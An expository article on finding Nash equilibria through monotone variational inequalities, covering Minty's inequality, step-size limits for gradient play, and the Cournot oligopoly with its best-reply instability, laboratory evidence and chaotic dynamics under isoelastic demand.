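# Computing Nash equilibria through monotone variational inequalities: which games allow it and which algorithms converge

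## Nash equilibria as solutions of a variational inequality

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. His proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no method for finding the equilibrium, and complexity theorists have since found strong evidence that no efficient method exists for games in general. Some classes of games are much easier. Hynd (2022), in *Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games*, identifies monotone games as a class where approximation is at least theoretically feasible. This wide class includes every two-player zero-sum game and many models of markets and networks.

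Monotonicity comes from the theory of variational inequalities. A variational inequality asks for a point x* in a convex set X at which a vector field F satisfies

⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. When F is the gradient of some function, this is the familiar first-order condition for a minimum over X: no direction that stays inside the set leads downhill. In a game F collects the gradients of several different cost functions, and usually no single function has F as its gradient. The inequality still makes sense, and under mild assumptions its solutions are the Nash equilibria.

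### The game and its operator

In a game with n players, player i chooses an action xᵢ from a nonempty, closed, convex set Xᵢ in some Euclidean space and incurs a cost Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ denotes the other players' actions. The cost is continuously differentiable and is convex in xᵢ when x₋ᵢ is fixed, though it need not be convex in all the actions jointly. Papers that use payoffs instead of costs call this a concave game and reverse the inequalities. *Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) gives as one example an auction of a divisible resource such as bandwidth, where each bidder receives a share proportional to their bid. Finite games also fit this setting, because a mixed strategy is a point in a simplex (the set of probability vectors) and a player's expected cost is linear in their own mixed strategy.

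Write X for the product X₁ × … × Xₙ. The game operator F stacks each player's gradient of their own cost with respect to their own action:

F(x) = (∇₁J₁(x), …, ∇ₙJₙ(x)).

Many papers call it the pseudo-gradient.

Awi, Hynd and Mawi (2020), in *Continuous time approximation of Nash equilibria*, work out a small game that is useful for checking each definition. Two players choose real numbers and pay

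J₁ = ½x₁² − x₁x₂ − x₁ and J₂ = ½x₂² + x₁x₂ − 2x₂,

so F(x) = (x₁ − x₂ − 1, x₁ + x₂ − 2). With no limits on the actions, the equilibrium is the point where F vanishes, (3/2, 1/2). Now confine both players to the interval [0, 1]. The equilibrium moves to (1, 1), where F equals (−1, 0): player 1 would still like to go higher, but the boundary is in the way. F is not zero there, yet the variational inequality holds, since every permitted change in x₁ is downward and raises player 1's cost.

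### Why the two problems have the same solutions

Suppose x* is a Nash equilibrium. Pick a player i and any other action yᵢ in Xᵢ. Since Xᵢ is convex, player i can move a fraction t of the way from xᵢ* towards yᵢ, and since x* is an equilibrium, the move cannot lower player i's cost. Divide the change in cost by t and let t shrink to zero:

⟨∇ᵢJᵢ(x*), yᵢ − xᵢ*⟩ ≥ 0.

Every player has an inequality of this kind, and summing them gives ⟨F(x*), y − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every y in X, which is the variational inequality.

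For the converse, suppose x* solves the variational inequality, and test it against a profile that differs from x* only in player i's block, with yᵢ in place of xᵢ*. All other terms of the inner product vanish, and player i's own inequality is left. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) ≥ Jᵢ(x*) + ⟨∇ᵢJᵢ(x*), yᵢ − xᵢ*⟩ ≥ Jᵢ(x*).

Player i cannot gain by switching to yᵢ. The player and the action were arbitrary, so x* is a Nash equilibrium.

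Convexity of the costs is used only for the converse, that every solution of the variational inequality is a Nash equilibrium. Without convexity, a solution is only guaranteed to be a quasi-Nash equilibrium, in which each player satisfies a first-order condition but may be at a maximum of their own cost. For example, a lone player with cost −x² on [−1, 1] satisfies this condition at x = 0, where the cost is highest. Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025) prove in *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* that a quasi-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the costs satisfy a condition of Polyak–Łojasiewicz type, which roughly means that a player's gradient can vanish only where their cost is lowest. The converse also requires X to be a product of the players' strategy sets, so that one player can deviate while the others keep their strategies fixed.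 Games in which players share a constraint need a different notion of equilibrium.

### Equilibria as fixed points of a projection

The same condition has a third form, and most algorithms start from it. Let Π(z) be the point of X nearest to z. A point p of X is the projection of z exactly when ⟨z − p, x − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every x in X. Put z = x* − ηF(x*) and p = x*, with any step size η > 0. The condition becomes −η⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0, which is the variational inequality again. So x* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

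x* = Π(x* − ηF(x*)).

Because X is a product, the projection acts on each player's block separately. The right-hand side is therefore what results when every player steps against their own gradient and projects back onto their own strategy set. This procedure is called gradient play, and the equilibria are exactly its fixed points.

An equilibrium exists if X is bounded. The map that sends x to Π(x − ηF(x)) is continuous and takes a compact convex set into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for variational inequalities generally. Nash worked with best responses instead, and because a player may have more than one, he needed Kakutani's theorem about set-valued maps. Neither theorem shows how to find the fixed point. If X is unbounded,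 there may be no equilibrium. For example, a single player with cost e^(−x) on the whole real line can always lower that cost by increasing x.

### Monotone operators

Four properties of F recur in convergence theorems. In the table, DF is the Jacobian matrix of F, and S = ½(DF + DFᵀ) is its symmetric part.

| Property | Requirement for all distinct x, y in X | Test on the Jacobian | Equilibria |
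|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 | S positive semidefinite everywhere | a convex set, possibly empty if X is unbounded |
| Strictly monotone | ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ > 0 | S positive definite everywhere is enough, but not necessary | at most one |
| Strongly monotone, constant μ > 0 | ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ μ‖x − y‖² | S − μI positive semidefinite everywhere | exactly one |
| Cocoercive, constant β > 0 | ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ β‖F(x) − F(y)‖² | S − β DFᵀDF positive semidefinite everywhere | a convex set on which F is constant |

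The Jacobian test works because the inner product in the second column is an average of ⟨v, DF v⟩ along the segment from y to x, with v = x − y, and only the symmetric part of DF contributes to this average. If X lies in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, as a simplex does, the test has to hold only for directions v parallel to that subspace. The strict case has no exact test because a strictly monotone function can have a zero derivative at a point, as x³ does at the origin.

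Monotonicity plays roughly the same role for variational inequalities as convexity does for minimisation. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) notes that a differentiable function is convex exactly when its gradient is monotone, strictly convex exactly when its gradient is strictly monotone, and strongly convex exactly when its gradient is strongly monotone.

What separates the four properties in practice is the effect of a single step of gradient play. Projection never pushes two points further apart. If two copies of the game start from x and y and each takes one step, their squared distance afterwards is therefore at most

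‖x − y‖² − 2η⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ + η²‖F(x) − F(y)‖².

The middle term can reduce the distance between the copies, while the last term can increase it. If F is strongly monotone with constant μ and Lipschitz with constant L, so that ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖, the bound becomes (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)‖x − y‖². For any step size below 2μ/L², the distance then shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. In the small game above, S is the identity matrix, so μ = 1, and L = √2; with η = ½, each step halves the squared distance to the equilibrium. Cocoercivity is a weaker condition but still limits the last term enough that the copies never move farther apart as long as η is at most 2β. Plain monotonicity ensures only that the middle term doesn't increase the distance. It doesn't limit the last term, which is why merely monotone games need better algorithms than gradient play.

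Potential games are at one end of the range. Their operator F is the gradient of a single function U, so its Jacobian is symmetric. The game is monotone exactly when U is convex, and finding an equilibrium is then ordinary convex minimisation. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) shows how restrictive this structure is. In one of its models, player i minimises ½xᵢ² + (Kᵢzᵢ − aᵢ)xᵢ, where zᵢ is a sum of the neighbours' actions weighted by Gᵢⱼ. A potential exists only if KᵢGᵢⱼ = KⱼGⱼᵢ for every pair, meaning that the two players' actions have equal effects on each other's marginal cost. The small game has this form, but its two effects are −1 and +1, so it has no potential even though it is strongly monotone.

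By contrast, two-player zero-sum games with costs linear in each player's action are monotone but not strictly monotone. If player 1's cost is x₁x₂ and player 2's is −x₁x₂, then F(x) = (x₂, −x₁), the Jacobian is antisymmetric, and S is zero, so the monotonicity inequality holds with equality everywhere. Borwein (2010), in *Fifty years of maximal monotonicity*, remarks that such skew operators are not exotic, since all of linear programming duality is about them.

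For finite games, Hynd gives a test that needs no calculus. It compares costs at two profiles of pure actions, s and t. For each player, add their cost when they play their action from t and everyone else plays s to their cost when they play their action from s and everyone else plays t. The game is monotone if, for every pair s and t, the sum of these costs over all players is at most the players' total cost at s plus their total cost at t. In a two-player zero-sum game both sides are zero, so the condition holds.

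### What monotonicity gives: Minty's inequality

The variational inequality evaluates F at the unknown point x*. The Minty inequality evaluates it everywhere else:

⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X.

At any profile x, the direction −F(x), in which the players want to move, never makes an obtuse angle with the direction to x*. An algorithm can use this because it can compute F at the current point without knowing x*.

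If F is monotone, every equilibrium x* satisfies Minty's inequality, since ⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0. The converse, known as Minty's lemma, requires only that F be continuous. Applying Minty's inequality at the point x* + t(x − x*), dividing by t, and letting t go to zero gives the variational inequality ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0. So in a monotone game with continuous F, the two inequalities have the same solutions.

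The set of equilibria is therefore convex. For each fixed x, Minty's inequality is linear in x*, so it defines a half-space, and the intersection of these half-spaces with X is convex. If F is strictly monotone, there is at most one equilibrium. If x and y were two different equilibria, adding the variational inequality for x, evaluated at y, to the one for y, evaluated at x, would give ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

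Some games are not monotone but still satisfy the Minty condition, which means that at least one point x* solves Minty's inequality. Such a point is an equilibrium by the lemma. The game may also have equilibria that do not solve Minty's inequality, and the full set of equilibria need not be convex.

Convexity in one's own action guarantees none of this. Suppose we change one sign in the zero-sum game above, so that both players have cost −x₁x₂ on the interval [−1, 1]. Each cost is linear, hence convex, in the player's own action. A player's best response is 1 if the other's action is positive, −1 if it is negative, and any action if it is 0. The equilibria are therefore three isolated points, (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1). The operator is F(x) = (−x₂, −x₁), and comparing (1, 1) with the origin gives an inner product of −2, so F is not monotone. Even the Minty condition fails, because only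 x* = (1, 1) satisfies it at x = (1, 1), and that candidate gives −4 at x = (−1, −1). The game has a potential, −x₁x₂, but this function is a saddle, so minimizing it is an ordinary nonconvex problem.

### Rosen's weights and the origins of the theory

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, brought these ideas into game theory. The paper proves existence and uniqueness, and also shows that a system of differential equations in which the players follow their gradients is globally stable for strictly concave games. Rosen's uniqueness condition, diagonal strict concavity, allows a positive weight rᵢ for each player. In terms of costs it asks that

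Σ rᵢ⟨∇ᵢJᵢ(x) − ∇ᵢJᵢ(y), xᵢ − yᵢ⟩ > 0 for all distinct x and y,

so that the weighted operator is strictly monotone. Rescaling a player's cost does not change what that player prefers, and on a product set the equilibria stay the same. Monotonicity, on the other hand, may appear or disappear. Take F(x) = (x₁ + 4x₂, x₂ − x₁). Its symmetric part has a negative eigenvalue, −½, and the game is not monotone. Give player 2 four times the weight of player 1, and the cross terms cancel, leaving a symmetric part with 1 and 4 on the diagonal.

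Rosen also gave a sufficient test, which requires the symmetric part of the weighted operator's Jacobian to be positive definite everywhere (in the cost convention). Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium*, describe a game in which two bidders split a resource in proportion to their bids. The game has a unique equilibrium but fails this test for every choice of weights. With equal weights, the symmetric part is diagonal, and it fails to be positive definite only on the edge where one bid is zero.

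The solution can also be unique under a condition used by Parise and Ozdaglar, which replaces the sum over players with a maximum. For any two profiles x and y, at least one player's term ⟨Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y), xᵢ − yᵢ⟩ must be at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖x − y‖². Operators that meet this condition are called uniform block P-functions, and they have exactly one solution on a closed product set. The unweighted operator (x₁ + 4x₂, x₂ − x₁) meets it. But at the profile (1, −1), the operator's inner product with the direction away from the equilibrium, the origin, is −1, so a unique solution need not satisfy Minty's inequality.

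The mathematics was first developed outside game theory. According to Borwein, George Minty introduced monotone operators for the abstract study of electrical networks, and Felix Browder and his school then applied them to partial differential equations. Guido Stampacchia developed variational inequalities in the 1960s, also to study differential equations, and the form with F evaluated at the solution is often named after him. The other form goes back to Minty (1967), *On the generalization of a direct method of the calculus of variations*.

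### Measuring nearness to equilibrium

An algorithm stops after finitely many steps, and the only solution can have irrational coordinates, so a computer may not be able to find it exactly. Convergence results therefore bound some measure of error.

The most direct approximate condition relaxes the variational inequality to ⟨F(x), y − x⟩ ≥ −ε for every y in X. If the costs are convex, player i can reduce its cost by at most ⟨∇ᵢJᵢ(x), xᵢ − yᵢ⟩ by switching to yᵢ while the other players' strategies stay fixed. These possible reductions therefore add up to at most ε across all players.

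In a zero-sum game, the standard measure of distance from equilibrium is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, called the exploitability gap or duality gap. If player 1 pays Φ(x₁, x₂) and player 2 receives it, the gap is the largest value of Φ(x₁, y₂) over y₂ minus the smallest value of Φ(y₁, x₂) over y₁. The gap is never negative and is zero exactly at equilibrium. For the game with costs x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ on [−1, 1], the gap is |x₁| + |x₂|.

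The residual of the projection map, ‖x − Π(x − ηF(x))‖, can be computed in any game of this kind with one evaluation of F and one projection. It too is zero only at equilibrium. Its size depends on η, so residuals are comparable only at the same step size. The distance to the equilibrium usually cannot be measured, but when a step of gradient play shrinks distances by a factor q < 1, the triangle inequality shows that this distance is at most the residual divided by 1 − q. For the small game with η = ½, this bound is about 3.4 times the residual. Without strong monotonicity or a similar property, no such bound is available in general.

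A convergence claim must also specify whether it concerns the last iterate, which is the profile the players reach at step T, or the average iterate, which is the mean of all profiles up to T. Awi and colleagues show the difference in continuous time, with players who adjust their actions against their gradients. In the small game with equilibrium (3/2, 1/2), play spirals in, and its distance from equilibrium shrinks like e^(−t). In the zero-sum game x₁x₂, play that starts at a distance ρ ≤ 1 from the equilibrium at the origin circles it at that distance forever. The exploitability gap of the current profile never falls below ρ, but the average over time lies within 2ρ/t of the equilibrium.

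Minty's inequality explains why averaging works. Let u(t) be the path of play and x any fixed profile. The squared distance ½‖u − x‖² grows at a rate of at most −⟨F(u), u − x⟩, which by monotonicity is at most −⟨F(x), u − x⟩. Integrate up to time t and divide by t. The average ū then satisfies

⟨F(x), x − ū⟩ ≥ −‖u(0) − x‖²/(2t),

which is Minty's inequality with slack that dies away like 1/t. In a bounded game any limit of the averages solves the exact inequality and is an equilibrium.

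The average is a good answer for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium, but it does not show that the players settle down, and in the circling game they never do. Averaging can also fail in games without monotonicity, where the equilibria need not form a convex set. For example, when both players have cost −x₁x₂, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria, but their midpoint (½, ½) is not, because either player can reduce their cost from −¼ to −½ by moving to 1.

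## Four firms choosing output: best replies diverge, smaller steps converge

In 1838, Cournot described a market in which a few firms sell the same good and each decides how much to produce. The price depends on the total output, so each firm's best output depends on what the others make. Cournot proposed that the firms could reach the equilibrium if each one produced, in every period, the output that would have been best against the others' outputs in the previous period. With linear demand and constant unit costs, this process converges for two firms but not for three or more. The game is still strongly monotone for any number of firms, and their outputs do converge if they adjust in smaller steps.

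### The market and its operator

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, built a market of this kind for a laboratory experiment. Four firms each choose an output qᵢ between 0 and 100. If total output is Q, the price is 100 − Q, and each unit costs 1 to make. Firm i's profit is therefore (99 − Q)qᵢ. Written as a cost, with its gradient, this is

Jᵢ(q) = (Q − 99)qᵢ and Fᵢ(q) = qᵢ + Q − 99.

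These formulas let the price go below zero when Q exceeds 100. The experiment had a price floor at zero. The floor doesn't change the best replies or the equilibrium, but it makes a firm's cost nonconvex in its own output, so this analysis leaves it out.

At an equilibrium where every firm produces, each Fᵢ is zero, so all four outputs are equal and 5qᵢ = 99. Each firm makes 19.8 units, the total is 79.2, the price is 20.8, and each firm earns about 392. If the firms colluded and made 12.375 units each, the price would be 50.5 and each would earn about 613. But any one of them could then earn more by raising its output to 30.9, so this is not an equilibrium.

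The Jacobian of F has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, so it is the identity plus the all-ones matrix. With n firms, its largest eigenvalue is n + 1, which corresponds to all firms changing output by the same amount. The other n − 1 eigenvalues are 1 and correspond to shifting output between firms while keeping the total fixed. Because the matrix is symmetric, its smallest eigenvalue is the strong monotonicity constant μ and its largest is the Lipschitz constant L. For four firms, μ = 1 and L = 5.

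### Why gradient play contracts

The previous section showed that if F is strongly monotone with constant μ and Lipschitz with constant L, one step of gradient play, T(x) = Π(x − ηF(x)), multiplies the squared distance between two profiles by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L². The bound uses the fact that projection never moves two points further apart.

Let p and r be the projections of z and w onto X. Then ⟨z − p, r − p⟩ ≤ 0 and ⟨w − r, p − r⟩ ≤ 0. Adding these and rearranging gives

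‖p − r‖² ≤ ⟨z − w, p − r⟩ ≤ ‖z − w‖ ‖p − r‖,

so p and r are no further apart than z and w.

When the step size η satisfies 0 < η < 2μ/L², the factor 1 − 2ημ + η²L² is less than 1, and so is its square root γ. If the players start at x₀ and apply T repeatedly, each step is at most γ times as long as the one before, so the step lengths have a finite sum and the profiles converge. Their limit is a fixed point of T and hence the game's unique Nash equilibrium. After k steps, the distance to the equilibrium is at most γᵏ times the initial distance. The argument doesn't require X to be bounded and doesn't use Brouwer's theorem.

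This is a standard result. *Galerkin Methods for Complementarity Problems and Variational Inequalities* (2013) proves it in a few lines by composing a projection with a contraction. *Small-Gain Nash* (Sharma, 2025) states it for general weighted distances and calls it classical. The step η = μ/L², used in *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (2024), minimises the bound and multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − μ²/L². If μ is zero, as in matching pennies, the range of permitted steps is empty.

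Contraction also keeps small errors from building up. If every step misses its target by at most δ, the distance dₖ to equilibrium satisfies dₖ₊₁ ≤ γdₖ + δ and eventually falls to about δ/(1 − γ) or less. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) proves a guarantee for approximate gradients and projections and uses it to compute equilibria of auctions. The same inequality applies when the steps are exact but the equilibrium moves by up to δ per period, for instance because demand drifts.

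For the four firms, the rule permits any step below 2/25, or 0.08. The recommended step is 0.04, which gives γ = √0.96, or about 0.98. At that rate, the proof guarantees a hundredfold reduction in distance only after 226 rounds.

### A wider range of steps

The firms can take much longer steps. The general proof combines the slowest and fastest rates at which F changes, as though both could occur along one displacement. In the Cournot market, F changes most slowly when output shifts between firms and fastest when total output changes. But in the small two-player game of the previous section, without limits on the actions, every displacement attains both bounds, and each step with η = ½ halves the squared distance, exactly as the formula predicts. The rule η < 2μ/L² therefore cannot be relaxed for strongly monotone games as a class.

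For the Cournot market we can follow each direction separately. Away from the boundary, a step multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by the identity minus η times the Jacobian. Differences between firms shrink by the factor 1 − η, and the deviation of total output changes by the factor 1 − (n + 1)η. Both factors lie strictly between −1 and 1 exactly when

0 < η < 2/(n + 1).

Projection cannot increase distances, so the same range of step sizes works when some outputs hit zero. The best step, η = 2/(n + 2), makes the two factors equal in size, and each round then multiplies the distance to equilibrium by n/(n + 2). With four firms, the step must be below 0.4, and the best step is 1/3, which gives factors of 2/3 and −2/3. Reducing the distance a hundredfold then takes 12 rounds.

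Cocoercivity gives the same limit on the step size. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) bases its convergence theorem for gradient play on this property and notes that every strongly monotone Lipschitz operator has it. These two conditions guarantee a cocoercivity constant of only μ/L², but when the Jacobian is constant, symmetric and positive semidefinite, the constant is 1/L. The limit from the previous section, twice the cocoercivity constant, is therefore 2/L, which is 2/5 here.

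The symmetry also means that this is a potential game. Each firm's output has the same effect on every other firm's marginal cost, and F is the gradient of

U(q) = ½(q₁² + … + q₄² + Q²) − 99Q.

Gradient play is therefore ordinary gradient descent on the strongly convex function U. No firm is trying to minimise U, and U differs from the firms' total cost, Q(Q − 99), which is minimised at the collusive output of 49.5.

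### Best reply is a step of one half

If the other firms together produce Q₋ᵢ, firm i's profit is largest at an output of ½(99 − Q₋ᵢ), or at zero if that number is negative. Gradient play with η = ½ sends qᵢ to

qᵢ − ½(qᵢ + Q − 99) = ½(99 − Q₋ᵢ),

and then projects onto the permitted outputs. The two rules are identical. A firm's own cost is quadratic in its output with second derivative 2, so half of the gradient takes the firm to the bottom of its own parabola.

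A step of ½ is below 2/(n + 1) only if n is less than 3, so Cournot's process is stable for two firms, oscillates forever without growing for three, and is unstable for four or more. The economist R. D. Theocharis published this result in 1960. Puu (2008), in *On the Stability of Cournot Equilibrium when the Number of Competitors Increases*, traces the argument to a 1939 article in Swedish by Tord Palander, who had presented much of it at a conference in 1936.

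| Firms | Step limit 2/(n + 1) | Best step | Distance factor at best step | Largest factor under best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 4.5 |

For two firms, best reply is the best possible constant step. For more firms it overshoots, because each firm corrects the whole imbalance as if the others would keep their output fixed. Suppose four identical firms each produce ¼d units less than their equilibrium output, so that total output is d too low. Each firm's three rivals are then ¾d short, and its best reply is to produce ⅜d more than its equilibrium output. All four do so at once, which puts total output 1½d above equilibrium.

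The next table starts two firms at 10 units and two at 20, and follows both processes for six rounds.

| Round | Best reply: firms 1 and 2, each | Firms 3 and 4, each | Total | Step ⅓: firms 1 and 2, each | Firms 3 and 4, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 24.5 | 29.5 | 108.0 | 19.7 | 26.3 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 36.0 | 15.4 | 19.9 | 70.7 |
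| 3 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 144.0 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.9 | 19.8 | 75.4 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 198.0 | 19.8 | 21.1 | 81.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 77.5 |

Under best reply, the firms' outputs become more alike, but total output swings further from its equilibrium value of 79.2. By round 4, the firms alternate between all producing nothing in one round and each producing the monopoly output of 49.5 in the next. With the smaller step, the distance to equilibrium falls by a third every round, from 13.9 to 1.2.

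Theocharis's linear equations allow negative outputs, so his solution grows without limit. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz (2008), in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, rule out negative outputs and prove that with five or more firms of equal cost, play ends in the cycle between zero and monopoly output from every starting point whose total output differs from the equilibrium total. Play converges from starting points with the equilibrium total, but a random start has probability zero of being one of them. For firms with different costs, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, prove that simultaneous best replies always end at an equilibrium or in a cycle of period two.

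Convergence also depends on timing. If the firms give best replies one at a time, each move minimises U over one firm's output, so U never rises. From the starting point in the table, one pass through the four firms brings the total from 60 to 79.7. Liu and colleagues give the potential as the reason that firms taking turns always reach equilibrium.

In 1961, economists objected that Theocharis's result depended on details of his model. *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets* (Villanova, Paradís and colleagues, 2012) recounts their replies. McManus and Quandt showed that if firms move continuously towards their best replies, the equilibrium is stable for any number of firms and any speeds of adjustment. Fisher reached the same conclusion but added that the tendency to instability still rises with the number of sellers, a remark that Villanova and colleagues find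 obscure. The step-size limit 2/(n + 1) gives the remark a definite meaning, because the longest step that converges shrinks as firms enter. Continuous adjustment remains stable because it corresponds to infinitely small steps, which are below the limit for every n.

In discrete time, a firm can move part of the way from its current output to its best reply. In this market, covering a fraction φ of that distance is the same as gradient play with η = φ/2. If all four firms use the same fraction, their outputs converge when that fraction is below 80%. Szidarovszky, Smith and Rassenti (2008), in *Cournot Models*, derive a stability condition that allows each firm its own fraction. In this market, if two firms move all the way to their best replies and the other two use equal fractions, those two must cover less than 4/7 of the distance for the process to be stable. If three firms move all the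 way, no positive fraction for the fourth makes the process stable.

Rising marginal costs can also stabilize best replies. If marginal cost rises by d for each unit a firm makes, best replies are stable when d > n − 3, so with four firms it must rise by more than 1 per unit. Puu thinks the paradox comes from assuming constant marginal cost, which places no limit on a firm's size. Adding firms then means adding more firms that could be large, whereas the economic question is about many small ones. When he gives each firm a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms grows, the instability disappears.

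Sharma's convergence certificate compares each player's own curvature with the size of the cross-effects, after choosing a weight for each player as Rosen did. It can establish contraction in games that are not monotone in the ordinary distance. But because it uses only the magnitudes of the cross-effects, it fails in the Cournot market with three or more firms, whatever the weights, even though F is strongly monotone with μ = 1. Each firm's own-curvature term is 2, and the cross-effects of two rivals are enough to cancel it.

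### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and colleagues tested whether Theocharis's instability occurs with real decision makers. In 1997 they recruited 48 subjects at Humboldt University in Berlin, almost half of them from fields other than economics and business, and formed twelve markets of four firms that each ran for 40 periods. After each period, subjects learned the total output of the other firms, the price and their own profit. An on-screen calculator could also compute the best reply to any total output of the other firms, which was meant to make subjects as likely as possible to follow Cournot's process.

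In six markets the subjects could change their output every period. In the other six, a random draw forced each subject to repeat the previous output with probability 1/3. If every firm that is free to move in these latter markets gives a best reply, firms move on average two thirds of the way to their best replies, and the expected next total is 132 − ⅔Q, where Q is the current total. On average, this is gradient play with η = 1/3. Huck and colleagues had already proved that the random process converges for any probability of repetition strictly between 0 and 1. From any state there is some chance that the firms will move in an order that lowers the potential all the way to equilibrium, where they stay.

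| | Free to change every period | Forced repeats | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total output, last 35 periods | 82.83 | 84.32 | 79.2 |
| Mean total output, last 20 periods | 83.98 | 82.56 | 79.2 |
| Standard deviation of total, first half | 13.57 | 16.41 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of total, second half | 8.15 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Full moves to the best reply | 5.2% | 5.4% | |
| Moves away from the best reply | 21.5% | 26.4% | |

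Theory predicted that total output would cycle forever in the markets with free adjustment. If it alternated between 0 and 198, its standard deviation would be 99, about twelve times the value observed in the second half of these markets. Mean output did not differ significantly between the two treatments, and the most common individual choices were close to 19.8.

Cournot's process assumes that each firm moves exactly to its best reply. The subjects did so only about 5% of the time, although they could find the best reply by pressing one button. In about half of the cases, they moved less than 80% of the way or didn't move at all. Huck and colleagues fitted a rule in which a subject moves partly towards the best reply and partly towards the average output of the other firms. In the markets with free adjustment, the estimated weights were 0.43 on the best reply and 0.32 on the other firms'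 average.

Imitation doesn't change total output, because moves towards the other firms' average only redistribute output between firms. For the total, a weight of 0.43 on the best reply is therefore equivalent to gradient play with a step of about 0.21, well below the stability limit of 0.4. That step would multiply the total's deviation from equilibrium by about −0.07 each period. The correlation between successive totals in these markets was −0.04, close to that multiplier and far from the −1.5 of pure best reply. Rough agreement is expected because the rule was fitted to these data, but the estimate puts the subjects inside the stable range.

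Results from other experiments conflict on whether theoretical instability matters. Cox and Walker (1998), in *Learning to play Cournot duopoly strategies*, ran markets with two firms and found that subjects learned to play stable interior equilibria within a few periods but did not play unstable ones. Huck and colleagues note the conflict and leave it to further experiments. A likely explanation is that the two-firm and four-firm games are unstable in different ways. In a duopoly with linear demand, best replies can diverge from an interior equilibrium only if marginal costs fall as output grows. Let dᵢ be the rate at which firm i's marginal cost falls. The Jacobian has 2 − d₁ and 2 − d₂ on the diagonal and 1 off it. Best replies are unstable when (2 − d₁)(2 − d₂) < 1, which is exactly when the Jacobian has a negative eigenvalue. Such a game is not monotone, and gradient play moves away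 from the interior equilibrium however small its steps. With four firms and constant costs, smaller steps are enough to restore convergence.

In markets with five sellers, Rassenti et al. (2000), in *Adaptation and convergence of behavior in repeated experimental Cournot games*, found that average total output was slightly above the equilibrium level, but the total kept varying and individual outputs did not converge. The sellers had private information and quite unequal costs, and Huck and colleagues suggest the cost differences as a possible reason for the lack of convergence. The experiment had no theoretically stable treatment for comparison, so it cannot show whether the number of firms was the cause.

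### Chaos when the slope has no bound

The safe range of step sizes depends on a finite Lipschitz constant, which may not exist under a different demand curve. Suppose consumers spend a fixed sum on the good whatever its price, which economists call isoelastic demand. In suitable units the price is 1/Q, and a firm with output xᵢ and unit cost α earns xᵢ/Q − αxᵢ. This game has the same mathematical form as the one in the previous section, where two bidders split a prize in proportion to their bids.

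This game is still monotone. For a change v in the outputs, let s be the sum of its entries and m their average weighted by market share. The quadratic form of the Jacobian is then

(Σvᵢ² − m² + (s − m)²)/Q²,

which is positive for every nonzero v when at least two firms produce and none has stopped. What fails is the Lipschitz condition. If all n firms produce the same amount x, the gradient changes with x at the rate (n − 1)/(n²x²), which grows without limit as output approaches zero. No single constant L covers all outputs, so the rule η < 2μ/L² gives no safe step.

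Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, show how badly a constant step can then behave. They start all firms at the same output, so that gradient play reduces to one equation:

x → x + η((n − 1)/(n²x) − α).

They prove that this process is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke once η reaches 3(n − 1)/(n²α²). This means cycles of every length exist, and an uncountable set of starting points produces paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and separate again. They find an output that returns to itself after exactly three rounds, then apply a theorem that a cycle of period three implies chaos. At the threshold, one such cycle runs through about 0.47, 3.88 and 1.65 times the equilibrium output. When output is low, the high price makes the firms overshoot the equilibrium by far, and they then cut back until output is low again.

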